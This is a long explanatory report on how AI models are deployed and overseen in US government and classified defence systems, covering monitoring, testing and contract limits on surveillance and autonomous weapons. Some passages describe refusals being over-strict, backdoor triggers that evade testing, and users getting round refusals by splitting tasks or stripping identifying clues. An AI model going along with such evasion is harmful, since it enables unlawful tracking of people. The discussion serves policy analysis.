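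In a memo attacking OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, Amodei described such safeguards in military use as "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He apparently wrote it within hours of the agreement's announcement and later apologised, as Fortune (2026) reported. His rivalry with OpenAI is a reason to distrust the percentages, but the technical point does not depend on them. It applies equally to Claude Gov, which has no blocking monitor to catch what the training misses. OpenAI says it relies on more than refusals, because it also runs its own classifiers and has security-cleared staff involved in the deployment.

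A forbidden programme can also consist of tasks that each look ordinary. Suppose an office wanted to monitor the political activity of people in one city. One employee might ask the model to tidy a spreadsheet of addresses, another to write code that matches two databases, and a third to summarise public posts. Each request resembles normal office work, and refusing all such requests would make the model useless. The model also could not connect the requests by itself, because it has no record of other conversations unless other software supplies one. Detecting the programme would require a person or system that can see requests from many users over time.

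Better training can deal with part of this. Yuan and colleagues found that refusal training is brittle when the user's intent is unclear, and that a strict choice between answering and refusing is especially unsuited to biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge is used for defence and attack. They instead train the model on whether its answer is safe, and put less weight on guessing what the user wants. The model can then give a general answer and leave out the dangerous detail. That helps a student, but an expert at the CDC may need the missing detail.

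An agency could instead state in the standing instructions that its users are, for example, cleared epidemiologists. This would probably prevent many mistaken refusals. It also means that whoever writes the instructions has a lot of influence over what the model will do, and in a classified system that person is unlikely to work for the developer.

### Who tests a model before classified use

Before a new Claude model goes into operational use, the cloud providers and the Department of War check its security and evaluate it independently, according to evidence from Anthropic that the government did not dispute in court. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with answers from people and baseline models. Anthropic does not run or supervise these checks, and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

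OpenAI seems to have a larger role. Its deliverables included testing and evaluation of the Mission Models, and the February amendment lets it place engineers with military units, including combatant commands. OpenAI's agreement also restates a defence department rule that autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must be rigorously tested in realistic conditions before deployment. That rule covers the whole system, of which the model may be one part.

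Tests of this kind are good at finding common faults, such as misreading intelligence reports, translating worse than the previous model, or refusing a routine task. If someone had tried the CDC's usual questions on the commercial Claude model beforehand, they would probably have discovered the refusals. The results stay valid over time because a deployed copy does not change by itself, but they become less reliable when staff start using the model for work the tests did not cover.

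Rare faults are much harder to find. If evaluators try 3,000 typical prompts and see no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000. A system that answers 100,000 such prompts a day could still fail nearly 100 times. Sampling is even less likely to find a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, because evaluators who never enter the trigger will see a normal model. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary, raised this fear about Claude, but it applies to any model whose inner workings nobody can fully understand.

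The choice of tests also depends on who is testing. A department that has asked for minimal refusals will treat a refusal as a defect, and has less reason to look for requests the model should have refused. Developers also have an interest in a good result. Under the July 2025 contracts, the companies forecast the risks of upcoming models for the Pentagon. Khlaaf told The Intercept that relying on them to report the dangers of their own products was a conflict of interest, and that she wanted independent assessment instead.

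## What can the developer see and change once the model is deployed?

On the Department of War's systems, Anthropic cannot see what people ask Claude and cannot stop it from answering. OpenAI says it runs its own monitoring software beside its models on classified networks, which would give it far more control than Anthropic has. In the unclassified government clouds, the cloud provider sets the monitoring rules, and the developer usually sees nothing.

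### Claude Gov after delivery

The best evidence on Claude Gov comes from Anthropic's lawsuit, because the government initially claimed that Anthropic could interfere with the model after deployment. In March 2026 Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a memorandum to justify treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk. He warned that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also feared "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

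In its August order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts, and cannot access, alter or shut down a model after deployment. Anthropic had submitted evidence that it had no technical means of doing so, and the government did not rebut it. Anthropic also cannot read the risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor, and the monitor cannot intervene. Updating the model means replacing all of it.

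The judge did not inspect any servers. In this kind of ruling, a fact counts as undisputed when the other side offers no evidence against it. The lack of such evidence matters a lot here, because the department and its contractors run the systems and the department had a strong motive to find a back door. Its record did not even outline how one would work. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

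Anthropic had made the same argument in April to a federal appeals court in Washington, saying it had no visibility, no technical ability to interfere and no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* reported. The court denied Anthropic's challenge to the designation in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In the California case, the government fell back on a different concern, that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivering it. Isolating the deployed copy does not prevent that, so the department has to rely on its own tests, which can miss a well-hidden trigger.

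Isolation also leaves Anthropic dependent on others to tell it how its models are used. The Wall Street Journal reported in March, as The Intercept notes, that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of that war. He said he did not know, which is believable given the court's findings.

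Michael said that during the contract negotiations, in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. But Anthropic had no way to detect a use that needed an exception, so the call would happen only if the department chose to make it.

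The risk scores are useful only if somebody reads them, and the court does not say who can.

The need to replace the whole model also weakens Claude's safeguards over time. Suppose someone publishes a wording that gets Claude to answer questions it would normally refuse. Anthropic can adjust the separate safeguards on its commercial service to catch that wording. The copy on a classified network stays vulnerable until Anthropic trains a replacement and the department tests and installs it, which the department may decide not to do.

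Anthropic's leverage is therefore limited to withholding the next model, because the installed copy keeps working. In early March, the military was using Claude extensively in Palantir's Maven system in the Iran war, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Days earlier, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the department to phase it out.

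### OpenAI's design for classified networks

OpenAI published its account on 28 February 2026, the day after it reached its agreement with the department. OpenAI said the model runs only in the cloud, inside a safety stack that the company runs and whose classifiers it can update. It also said that security-cleared OpenAI engineers help the government's users, and that cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop".

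OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack, and that the design will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. The red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

A classifier is a separate program from the model, so when users find a way around it, OpenAI can retrain it without changing the model. On a network cut off from the internet, somebody still has to bring the new version in and install it. OpenAI has not said how long that takes or whether the department must approve each update.

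If the design works as described, OpenAI has some of the power that Michael accused Anthropic of having. A company that can update a blocking classifier at its own discretion can change what the system will do in the middle of an operation. Perhaps the department was willing to accept this from OpenAI, or perhaps OpenAI's discretion is narrower in practice than its announcement suggests. It is hard to tell, because OpenAI has not disclosed:

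- who reads the classifiers' alerts, and whether those people see the prompt or only a score
- whether an alert may leave the classified network
- whether the classifiers can block a request or only flag it
- whether the department can override them or switch them off
- what being "in the loop" involves for the researchers, who could be reviewing flagged prompts every day or joining an occasional call

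Whether alerts can leave the network probably matters most. If they have to stay inside, only cleared staff with access to that network can act on them, and those staff could not describe a violation to most of their company. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but the executives making that decision might not be allowed to see the evidence.

OpenAI's contract may settle some of these points. The amendment of 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it before releasing the document to The Intercept. The released documents for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet produced those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one.

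OpenAI announced the safeguards before it had finished negotiating them. Connie LaRossa, who leads its US national security policy, said several days later that the terms "are still being negotiated". The Decoder reported that a three-month implementation period was meant to settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms.

OpenAI's account also covers only its own agreement. Agencies can get GPT-5.2 through Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds as well, and OpenAI does not say in its announcement that its classifiers or staff monitor use there. The agreement does not cover the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new one.

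### The dispute over "safety theater"

Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as mostly "safety theater" because of the limits on what software can detect. For example, he wrote that a model cannot determine whether its data came from customers who consented or was "bought in sketchier ways".

Palantir had offered both Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. Amodei thought Palantir saw it as a way to placate unhappy employees or hide from them what was happening. But a person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans said OpenAI was not working with Palantir on defence, so Amodei's low opinion of the offer is weak evidence about OpenAI's own classifiers.

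His point about missing information does apply to classifiers. A classifier receives the same text as the model, so a user who lies about the source of a file can mislead both. But a classifier can be part of a system that compares many users' requests, or that passes a suspicious one to a person, who could call the user and ask where the file came from.

OpenAI has not said whether its system assesses requests together or alerts anyone. If it does neither, much of Amodei's criticism is fair.

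OpenAI criticized other developers, saying they relied mainly on usage policies. The court's findings partly support this in Anthropic's case, because the company has no technical means of enforcing its policy on the department.

Anthropic kept some safeguards trained into its models, and its policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare outright. OpenAI's agreement ties its limits largely to existing law and department policy. OpenAI's limits may therefore be more permissive but easier for it to enforce.

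### Does cloud hosting rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI's contract covers only the cloud, which the company says "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons". It argues that such weapons would need "edge deployment", meaning a model that runs on a device in the field, such as a computer inside the weapon.

Some weapons cannot rely on a frontier model in a distant data centre. A drone that has to keep working while an enemy jams its radio could lose its connection to the model. A weapon that must react in a fraction of a second cannot wait for a request to reach the data centre and a reply to come back. Frontier models are also far too large to run on the computers in small drones.

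Other weapons can stay connected to a data centre. The defence department's Directive 3000.09, which OpenAI's contract cites, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That definition doesn't depend on where the computer selecting the targets is. Crews already fly large drones over satellite links from other continents, and software in a data centre could receive the same video and send back the same commands. A delay of several seconds would matter little if the target were a parked lorry.

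The work can also be split between programs. A cloud model might search images, choose targets and write out their coordinates, and another program might send these to missiles that need only simple guidance to reach them. No human would have chosen the target, even though OpenAI's model would not be on the weapon.

A cloud model could also help write the software for a drone that then needs no connection to OpenAI. Weapons that can operate without a connection already exist. The Intercept cites an August New York Times report on the use of fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software running on Nvidia chips.

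OpenAI relies on the contract, the law, its staff and its safety stack as well as on cloud hosting. Hosting the model in the cloud helps the safety stack because it lets OpenAI's classifiers examine requests. Automated targeting might leave a recognisable pattern, such as thousands of nearly identical image requests sent faster than anyone could type. But the classifiers could not detect whether an officer reviewed the coordinates afterwards. Cloud-only hosting excludes some autonomous weapons, but OpenAI's broader claim is too strong.

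### Monitoring in the unclassified clouds

In commercial Azure, Microsoft filters prompts and answers in real time and separately looks for repeated signs of abuse. When it finds them, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. An AI model usually does the first review, and authorised Microsoft employees do more where necessary. Microsoft notifies customers of potential abuse and warns them to be ready to respond to avoid a service interruption. Approved customers can have prompt storage and human review switched off, although automated review may continue. Microsoft does not make the prompts available to OpenAI in either case.

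As of June 2026, Microsoft stated that "not all features" of abuse monitoring were enabled in Azure Government. It made the customer responsible for "reasonable technical and operational measures" to detect and limit misuse. The content filter is on by default, and an agency can apply to have it changed.

Microsoft does not list the missing features alongside this rule, so it is unclear whether its employees ever review an agency's prompts. They probably did not in July 2025, because human review in the commercial service depends on stored prompts, and Microsoft said then that no Azure OpenAI feature enabled in Azure Government stored customer data at rest. By June 2026 Microsoft was explaining where stored data would stay, so this may have changed.

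There is a case for leaving this work to the agency, which knows who the user is, what they are working on and whether a supervisor approved it. A Microsoft employee reading a sample of prompts would not know these things.

Model developers traditionally saw nothing on Amazon Bedrock. AWS runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter. As of April 2026, AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* stated that Bedrock did not store prompts or answers or share them with developers. Bedrock's abuse detection was automated.

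AWS says this detection might look for breaches of the developer's usage policy as well as AWS's own. Amazon's software could therefore check whether customers follow Anthropic's rules without showing Anthropic the prompts. These checks would often be difficult to get right. AWS warns public-sector customers that safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need, and gives the example of law enforcement analysts reviewing threatening messages.

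In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring customers who used its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Bedrock to share their prompts and the answers with it, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic would keep the data for 30 days, with human review. It said it needed this to catch new attacks and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), and indicated that future models of similar capability would carry the same condition. The requirement did not apply to Claude Opus 4.8 and other earlier models.

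The models were available for only three days before Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access, citing a US export control directive. The data-sharing condition had already drawn complaints. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between customers and developers. An organisation could block the sharing for all its accounts, but AWS gave security teams no advance notice. Changes to the setting appeared under a different log source from ordinary Bedrock activity, so existing alarms could miss them.

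InfoQ does not discuss whether the condition would apply in GovCloud. An air-gapped copy of such a model could not meet it, because the prompts could not reach Anthropic. If Anthropic supplies these models to isolated networks, it will have to do without monitoring that it calls a safety requirement elsewhere.

### One prompt in five systems

Suppose a defence analyst has a file that their agency bought from a data broker. It lists several thousand phones, all in Ohio, by advertising ID, with times and coordinates but no names. The analyst asks a model to work out where each phone is at night, match those places to property records, and write a profile of each owner, including their workplace, place of worship and regular contacts.

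Anthropic's policy for defence work bans mass surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI's agreement bars deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data. The model might refuse the request in any of the five systems, especially because coordinates in Ohio suggest that the people are American. The analyst could remove that clue by asking only for code to do the matching, then running the code on the file without the model.

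If the analyst uses Claude Fable 5 on commercial Bedrock under the June terms, Anthropic receives the prompt and the answer. Its safeguards may block the request. If they flag it, someone at Anthropic can read it.

In commercial Azure, the request would probably pass the content filter, which screens for material such as hate speech and violence. If the analyst sent many similar requests, Microsoft's monitoring might detect the pattern. A Microsoft employee might then read a sample, and the company could notify the customer. OpenAI would not see the prompts.

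The filter in Azure Government would probably let the request through as well. After that, the agency is responsible for noticing it.

When Claude Gov runs on an air-gapped network, the monitor gives each prompt a risk score. Even if the score is high, Claude answers unless its training leads it to refuse. Anthropic doesn't see the prompts or the scores.

In OpenAI's classified design, a classifier examines the prompt and may recognise it as tracking of Americans. OpenAI has not explained what happens next.

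| System | Who logs it | Who can read it | Who can block it, apart from the model refusing | Who can be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 on commercial Bedrock (June 2026 terms) | Anthropic, for 30 days | Anthropic's reviewers | Anthropic's safeguards, in some cases | Anthropic finds out directly |
| OpenAI model in commercial Azure | Microsoft, if its monitoring selects the prompt | Authorised Microsoft employees | Microsoft, by filtering or by suspending access | The customer, through a notice from Microsoft |
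| OpenAI model in Azure Government | The agency, if it keeps logs; any logging by Microsoft is unclear | The agency; any review by Microsoft is unclear | Microsoft's filter, or the agency's own controls | The agency's managers and overseers |
| Claude Gov on an air-gapped network | The monitor records a score; the department or a contractor may keep the text | The department and contractors with access, but not Anthropic | The department or a contractor, but not Anthropic | The department's managers and overseers; Anthropic only if somebody tells it |
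| OpenAI's classified design | Undisclosed, though OpenAI's classifiers examine it | Undisclosed; possibly cleared OpenAI staff | OpenAI's classifiers, if they can block | Undisclosed; possibly cleared OpenAI staff |

An analyst acting alone could be caught in any of these systems if the agency keeps logs and somebody reads them. But if the agency itself ordered the profiles on the Claude Gov network, Anthropic would probably learn of them only from a person willing to report them, because everyone who can read the prompt works for the department or one of its contractors. In OpenAI's design, one of its cleared employees might see an alert, but OpenAI has not said whom that employee would be allowed to tell.

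## What do usage policies and contracts allow government customers to do?

When a developer cannot see or block requests on a network, the main protections left are the model's training and the developer's written rules. Some companies have loosened their rules quickly. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" use until 2024. The Intercept notes that in 2025 Google dropped its ban on using its AI for surveillance or for technologies meant mainly to injure people.

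### Anthropic's exceptions for government

In 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its general usage policy that let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, such as tracing human traffickers, uncovering sabotage campaigns, or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, the second level on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be.

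By January 2026 the policy for defence work allowed much more. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, which obtains new material, as well as analysis of material an agency already holds. The change on cyber operations may be smaller than it appears, because the word "malicious" in the 2024 wording arguably left room for attacks that a government had authorised.

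The defence policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout. When the department asked for Claude on GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but not these two.

The court does not quote a definition of either ban. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, describes fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the selection and the engagement of targets. On that reading, Claude could draw up a list of targets as long as an officer approved each strike, even after only a few seconds of review. The military's reported use of Claude for "target identification" in Iran may therefore not have broken the policy. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation.

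### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" instruction

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected even narrow limits of this kind in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured".

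That phrase would cover contracts with cloud providers and integrators as well as with the developer. The department seems to have applied the policy before the deadline, since it described its 1 May agreements with eight companies as being for "lawful operational use".

An "any lawful use" clause does not make an unlawful use lawful. It also does not specify who decides whether a task is lawful. On a classified network, the department's own lawyers will usually be the first, and often the only, people to decide.

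Permission to use a model is also different from permission to change it. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes an August 2025 guide that helps the department's contracting officers obtain the rights to modify and upgrade AI systems, with or without the original contractor. A department with those rights and access to the weights could retrain a model to refuse less. If it had only an "any lawful use" clause, it would have to ask the developer.

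### Did civilian agencies adopt the same clause?

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies buy through, proposed a similar clause in March 2026 but appears to have abandoned it. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract.

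The draft went further than Hegseth's instruction by also stating that an AI system "must not refuse" to produce an answer because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA added that compliance would not require retraining a model or altering its weights. A supplier could therefore have complied by removing a filter or rewriting the standing instructions, but refusals that came from training would have remained.

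After heavy criticism from industry, GSA published a new draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that this draft limited the government's licence to the purposes and scope of the contract and to the model's commercially available features. An agency buying the commercial product would have had little basis for demanding a version without the usual refusals.

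GSA issued the final clause in late September as a "class deviation", which changes its purchasing rules before a formal rulemaking, and it took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes since June, and a return of the "any lawful" licence is not among them. Civilian agencies that buy through GSA therefore probably have no standard clause like the Pentagon's, although an agency could still negotiate one for itself.

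Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) says that GSA's final clause overrides a supplier's terms of service where the two conflict, including terms that a customer accepts by clicking. Most of the clause protects government data, and a developer's ban on surveillance does not obviously conflict with that. Enforcing such a ban could be harder, because companies that provide hosting, support or security may see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A developer that wanted to read prompts would have to argue that enforcing its usage policy was part of performing the contract.

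The government can also put pressure on a supplier in other ways. It can suspend use of a model at any time, and it can test the model for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that worried some of the groups that commented on the drafts. In an interview for *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", though with less scope than under the earlier drafts.

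### Whose rules bind the agency?

A usage policy works as a set of contract terms, so it binds whoever accepted it. An agency that buys directly from the developer is normally bound, but when an agency buys through an integrator, the policy may bind only the integrator.

Suppose an agency buys a Claude-based tool from an integrator. The integrator has accepted Anthropic's ban on a certain use, but its own contract with the agency allows any lawful use. If the agency then uses the tool in the banned way, it has not breached the only contract it signed. Anthropic can complain to the integrator, which had agreed to the ban.

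The defence department's systems carried some of this risk, because the department's platform partners, rather than the department itself, had accepted Anthropic's policy. The policy bound the department only if its contracts with those partners repeated Anthropic's two bans.

Agencies that use a model through a cloud provider may also have to follow the provider's rules. AWS has its own usage policy alongside each developer's, and Microsoft makes the agency responsible for taking reasonable measures against misuse. Either company's rules may differ from the "lawful operational use" that both accepted in May for the Pentagon's classified networks.

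The government also applies its own terms to developers through its contractors. GSA's final clause requires a contractor to impose the clause on subcontractors that design, deploy or operate a model handling government data. A small contractor may be unable to do this. In a comment on the March draft, the law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would be certifying that its AI supplier complied with every part of the clause, even though its only agreement with that supplier was a click-through contract it could not negotiate. The final version sets a more realistic standard of "best efforts" for vetting subcontractors, but the prime contractor is still responsible for implementing the clause.

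### OpenAI's clauses on weapons

Of the Pentagon's current model suppliers, only OpenAI has published much of its contract wording. It released what it called "the relevant language" on 28 February 2026 and added two sentences on 2 March.

The text begins by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The department sets its own operational requirements, and OpenAI's post does not identify the protocols.

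The next sentence bars the department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". In a letter asking Hegseth for the terms of the classified agreements, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) points out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The ban therefore depends mainly on the department's own policy.

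That policy is Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This may not require human control of each strike, because a commander could exercise judgment by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. If the department considers that enough, the contract would not stop OpenAI's model from choosing the targets. Warren asked Hegseth how the department decides what level is "appropriate".

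OpenAI describes its red line without any such condition, as "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". Its spokesperson repeated the unconditional version to The Intercept in September and said that the signed agreement reflected it, but the published clause is weaker. The contract is also weaker than OpenAI's red line on high-stakes automated decisions, since it bars only those that already need a human's approval under existing law or policy.

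The contract requires testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, so the parties probably expected the model to play some part in them. They may have had in mind a semi-autonomous weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected.

### OpenAI's clauses on surveillance

The original surveillance wording mostly repeats duties the department already had. When the department handles private information in intelligence work, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and with the main statutes and executive order on intelligence. Its directives also require it to have "a defined foreign intelligence purpose".

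OpenAI then lists a ban on "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Almost any limit, such as a supervisor's approval or a list of search terms, could make monitoring "constrained". "Private information" might not include location records that a data broker sells to anyone who pays. The phrase "as consistent with these authorities" is hard to parse, but it seems to tie the ban to existing law. On 28 February OpenAI said it had made explicit in the contract that lawful use did not include mass domestic surveillance, but none of the wording it published that day makes this explicit.

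Another sentence bars the use of the system for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The act limits when the armed forces can enforce the law at home, but other statutes, including the Insurrection Act, make exceptions. The department could use the system wherever one of those exceptions allowed its troops to act.

The additions of 2 March are much stronger. They bar the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". They also record the department's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The words "mass" and "unconstrained" do not appear, so the ban covers tracking even one American and is stricter in this respect than Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance. It would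 also cover the earlier example of the analyst with a purchased file of phones in Ohio, because the analyst's aim was to identify and profile the owners.

The word "intentionally" means that OpenAI's contract may not cover unintended tracking of Americans. Suppose an analyst asks a model to search purchased location records for the contacts of a foreign spy, and it returns the movements of 400 Americans who stayed at the same hotel. The analyst never set out to track those guests, so nobody has clearly broken the contract. Anthropic had raised this risk in its negotiations with the department, warning that Claude could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

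A ban that applied regardless of intent would have been hard for the department to accept, though, because many large datasets include some Americans and it could break such a rule by accident every day. Intelligence agencies already have "minimisation" rules on when they must delete or mask information about Americans that they gather while targeting foreigners. OpenAI could have asked for a similar duty that applied to the model's output, but if it did, it has not published the clause.

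Two smaller points of wording could also matter:

- The phrase "U.S. persons" generally covers citizens, permanent residents and some American organisations. It does not cover a foreign student or a tourist in Ohio.
- The ban begins "Consistent with applicable laws". This could simply mean that the ban agrees with the law. A government lawyer could argue that it limits the ban to surveillance that the law already forbids, which would take away most of its value.

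### The exclusion of the NSA

OpenAI also announced on 2 March that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. OpenAI would need a new agreement to serve them. This could be a large restriction, because the NSA intercepts far more communications than any other part of the department.

OpenAI described the assurance but did not include it in the contract wording it quoted, so its exact terms are unknown. The assurance also excludes organisations rather than kinds of work. The armed services and combatant commands have their own intelligence staff, and the contract has a clause on "intelligence activities", so the parties evidently expected some intelligence work. A command could use the model to analyse material it had received from the NSA.

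The assurance does not mention Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models in its Top Secret cloud under a separate arrangement. OpenAI's agreement with the department might not cover an intelligence agency that buys the models through Microsoft.

### Would the limits survive a change in the law?

OpenAI says in its post that the department would have to keep to current standards even if the government later relaxed them, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today".

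The published wording only partly supports this. It cites only one rule by a dated version, the January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, in the sentence on testing. The years in "FISA Act of 1978" and "National Security Act of 1947" are parts of the laws' names. Congress has amended both laws many times, and the parties are very unlikely to have meant the original 1978 text of FISA.

The other clauses refer to "applicable" laws and directives, or to cases where policy "requires" human control. Such words ordinarily refer to the rules in force when the department uses the model. If Hegseth dropped a requirement for human control, the testing duty might survive, but the ban on directing autonomous weapons would cover fewer cases.

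He would not need Congress for that. The January memorandum ordered the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. It also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements", and lists testing and evaluation among the possible barriers. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, but it is unclear whether the board could waive it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who sets up the board, also led the department's negotiations with Anthropic. The president can likewise rewrite Executive Order 12333, the main order on intelligence activities, without a vote.

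OpenAI's claim is more convincing for the ban on domestic surveillance, because that ban is written into the contract itself. A new law that permitted such surveillance would not automatically cancel a promise not to use this model for it. The department's best argument would again rest on the phrase "Consistent with applicable laws".

The unpublished parts of the contract may include a sentence that ties it to the law as it stood on a certain date. If so, OpenAI could settle most of this by releasing that sentence. Without one, the department could also change its practice by reinterpreting a law, and on classified matters OpenAI might never learn of the new interpretation.

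If OpenAI and the department disagreed over what their agreement means, the work would not necessarily pause. Trope explains that a standard federal clause requires a contractor to keep performing while a dispute is pending. If OpenAI's agreement includes that clause, the department's reading would prevail in practice until the dispute was resolved.

The Intercept's conclusion that the deal "ultimately allows for any uses the government deems legal" is about right for the weapons clause but too sweeping for surveillance. The March wording appears to forbid some surveillance that the law allows, above all tracking Americans with purchased data.

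### What is known of the other companies' terms

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed contracts with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to The Intercept, the companies agreed to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best models, brief it on likely advances, and take part in simulated exercises with its staff. Google also agreed to run seminars on "responsible AI" and report on how adversaries use the technology.

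Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits, because the same firms had signed up to build "autonomous systems". That phrase is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it also covers drones that deliver supplies, and Anthropic signed this language while its usage policy banned lethal autonomous warfare. A company's limits may also be in a different document from its list of deliverables, so one released contract without a ban does not prove that there was none.

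For classified networks, most of the documents needed for the comparison are not public. As of September 2026, the government had not given The Intercept its agreements with Google or xAI. Anonymous sources had said in February that both companies accepted "all lawful uses".

| Company | Use that the known terms permit | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (defence policy, January 2026) | Foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection, offensive cyber operations | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare |
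| OpenAI (classified agreement, as published in March 2026) | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Google (classified agreement, May 2026) | Lawful operational use | Wording not released by the government |
| xAI, through SpaceX (classified agreement, May 2026) | Lawful operational use | Wording not released by the government |
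| Microsoft and AWS (classified agreements, May 2026) | Lawful operational use | Wording not released by the government |

The May agreements may also have changed OpenAI's terms. In July, Warren asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February, whether all eight companies had signed the same text, and whether the department had offered any of them narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. OpenAI had asked for its terms to be available to every developer, but it is not known whether Google or xAI accepted them.

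Google's public AI principles are a poor guide to its Pentagon contract, because a company can leave its principles unchanged and still sign a contract that doesn't require the customer to follow them. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes how he fought the deal from inside the company and says that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, insisted that the AI principles "haven't changed".

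### Should a supplier limit lawful use?

The government argues that it should have the authority to decide how the military uses AI, because voters choose the president and Congress, and courts can overrule both. An AI company's managers are unelected and cannot see most of the intelligence behind a military decision. At a meeting in February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

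This argument does not depend on trusting the present administration. If suppliers could set conditions on lawful government work, one might forbid the use of its model for border enforcement and another for environmental inspections. An agency that used several models would have to follow a different set of rules for each company, and the companies could change those rules at each contract renewal. Soldiers would also have to know during an operation which tools they could use for which lawful orders.

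Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that it was "worrying" for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". Amodei accepts that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

However, refusing to sell something does not give a company control over the buyer. When more than 3,000 Google employees objected to Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, Google kept working on its existing contract but did not seek the next one. The department carried on with other suppliers. The department also chooses whether to accept a condition in a contract, and it can buy elsewhere if it dislikes one. A condition would come closer to a veto if every capable developer insisted on it, but in May the department signed agreements with eight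 companies for lawful operational use.

The opposing argument is that "lawful" is too low a standard when the law was written for older technology. The clearest example is purchased data. Amodei points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. The labor needed to analyze these records has long limited their use. If an analyst needed two hours to build a profile of one person, profiling a million people would take about 1,000 analysts a full year. If a model did the work, the main limits would be computing time and money. People would then lose a practical protection that the law relied on, without any change in the law itself.

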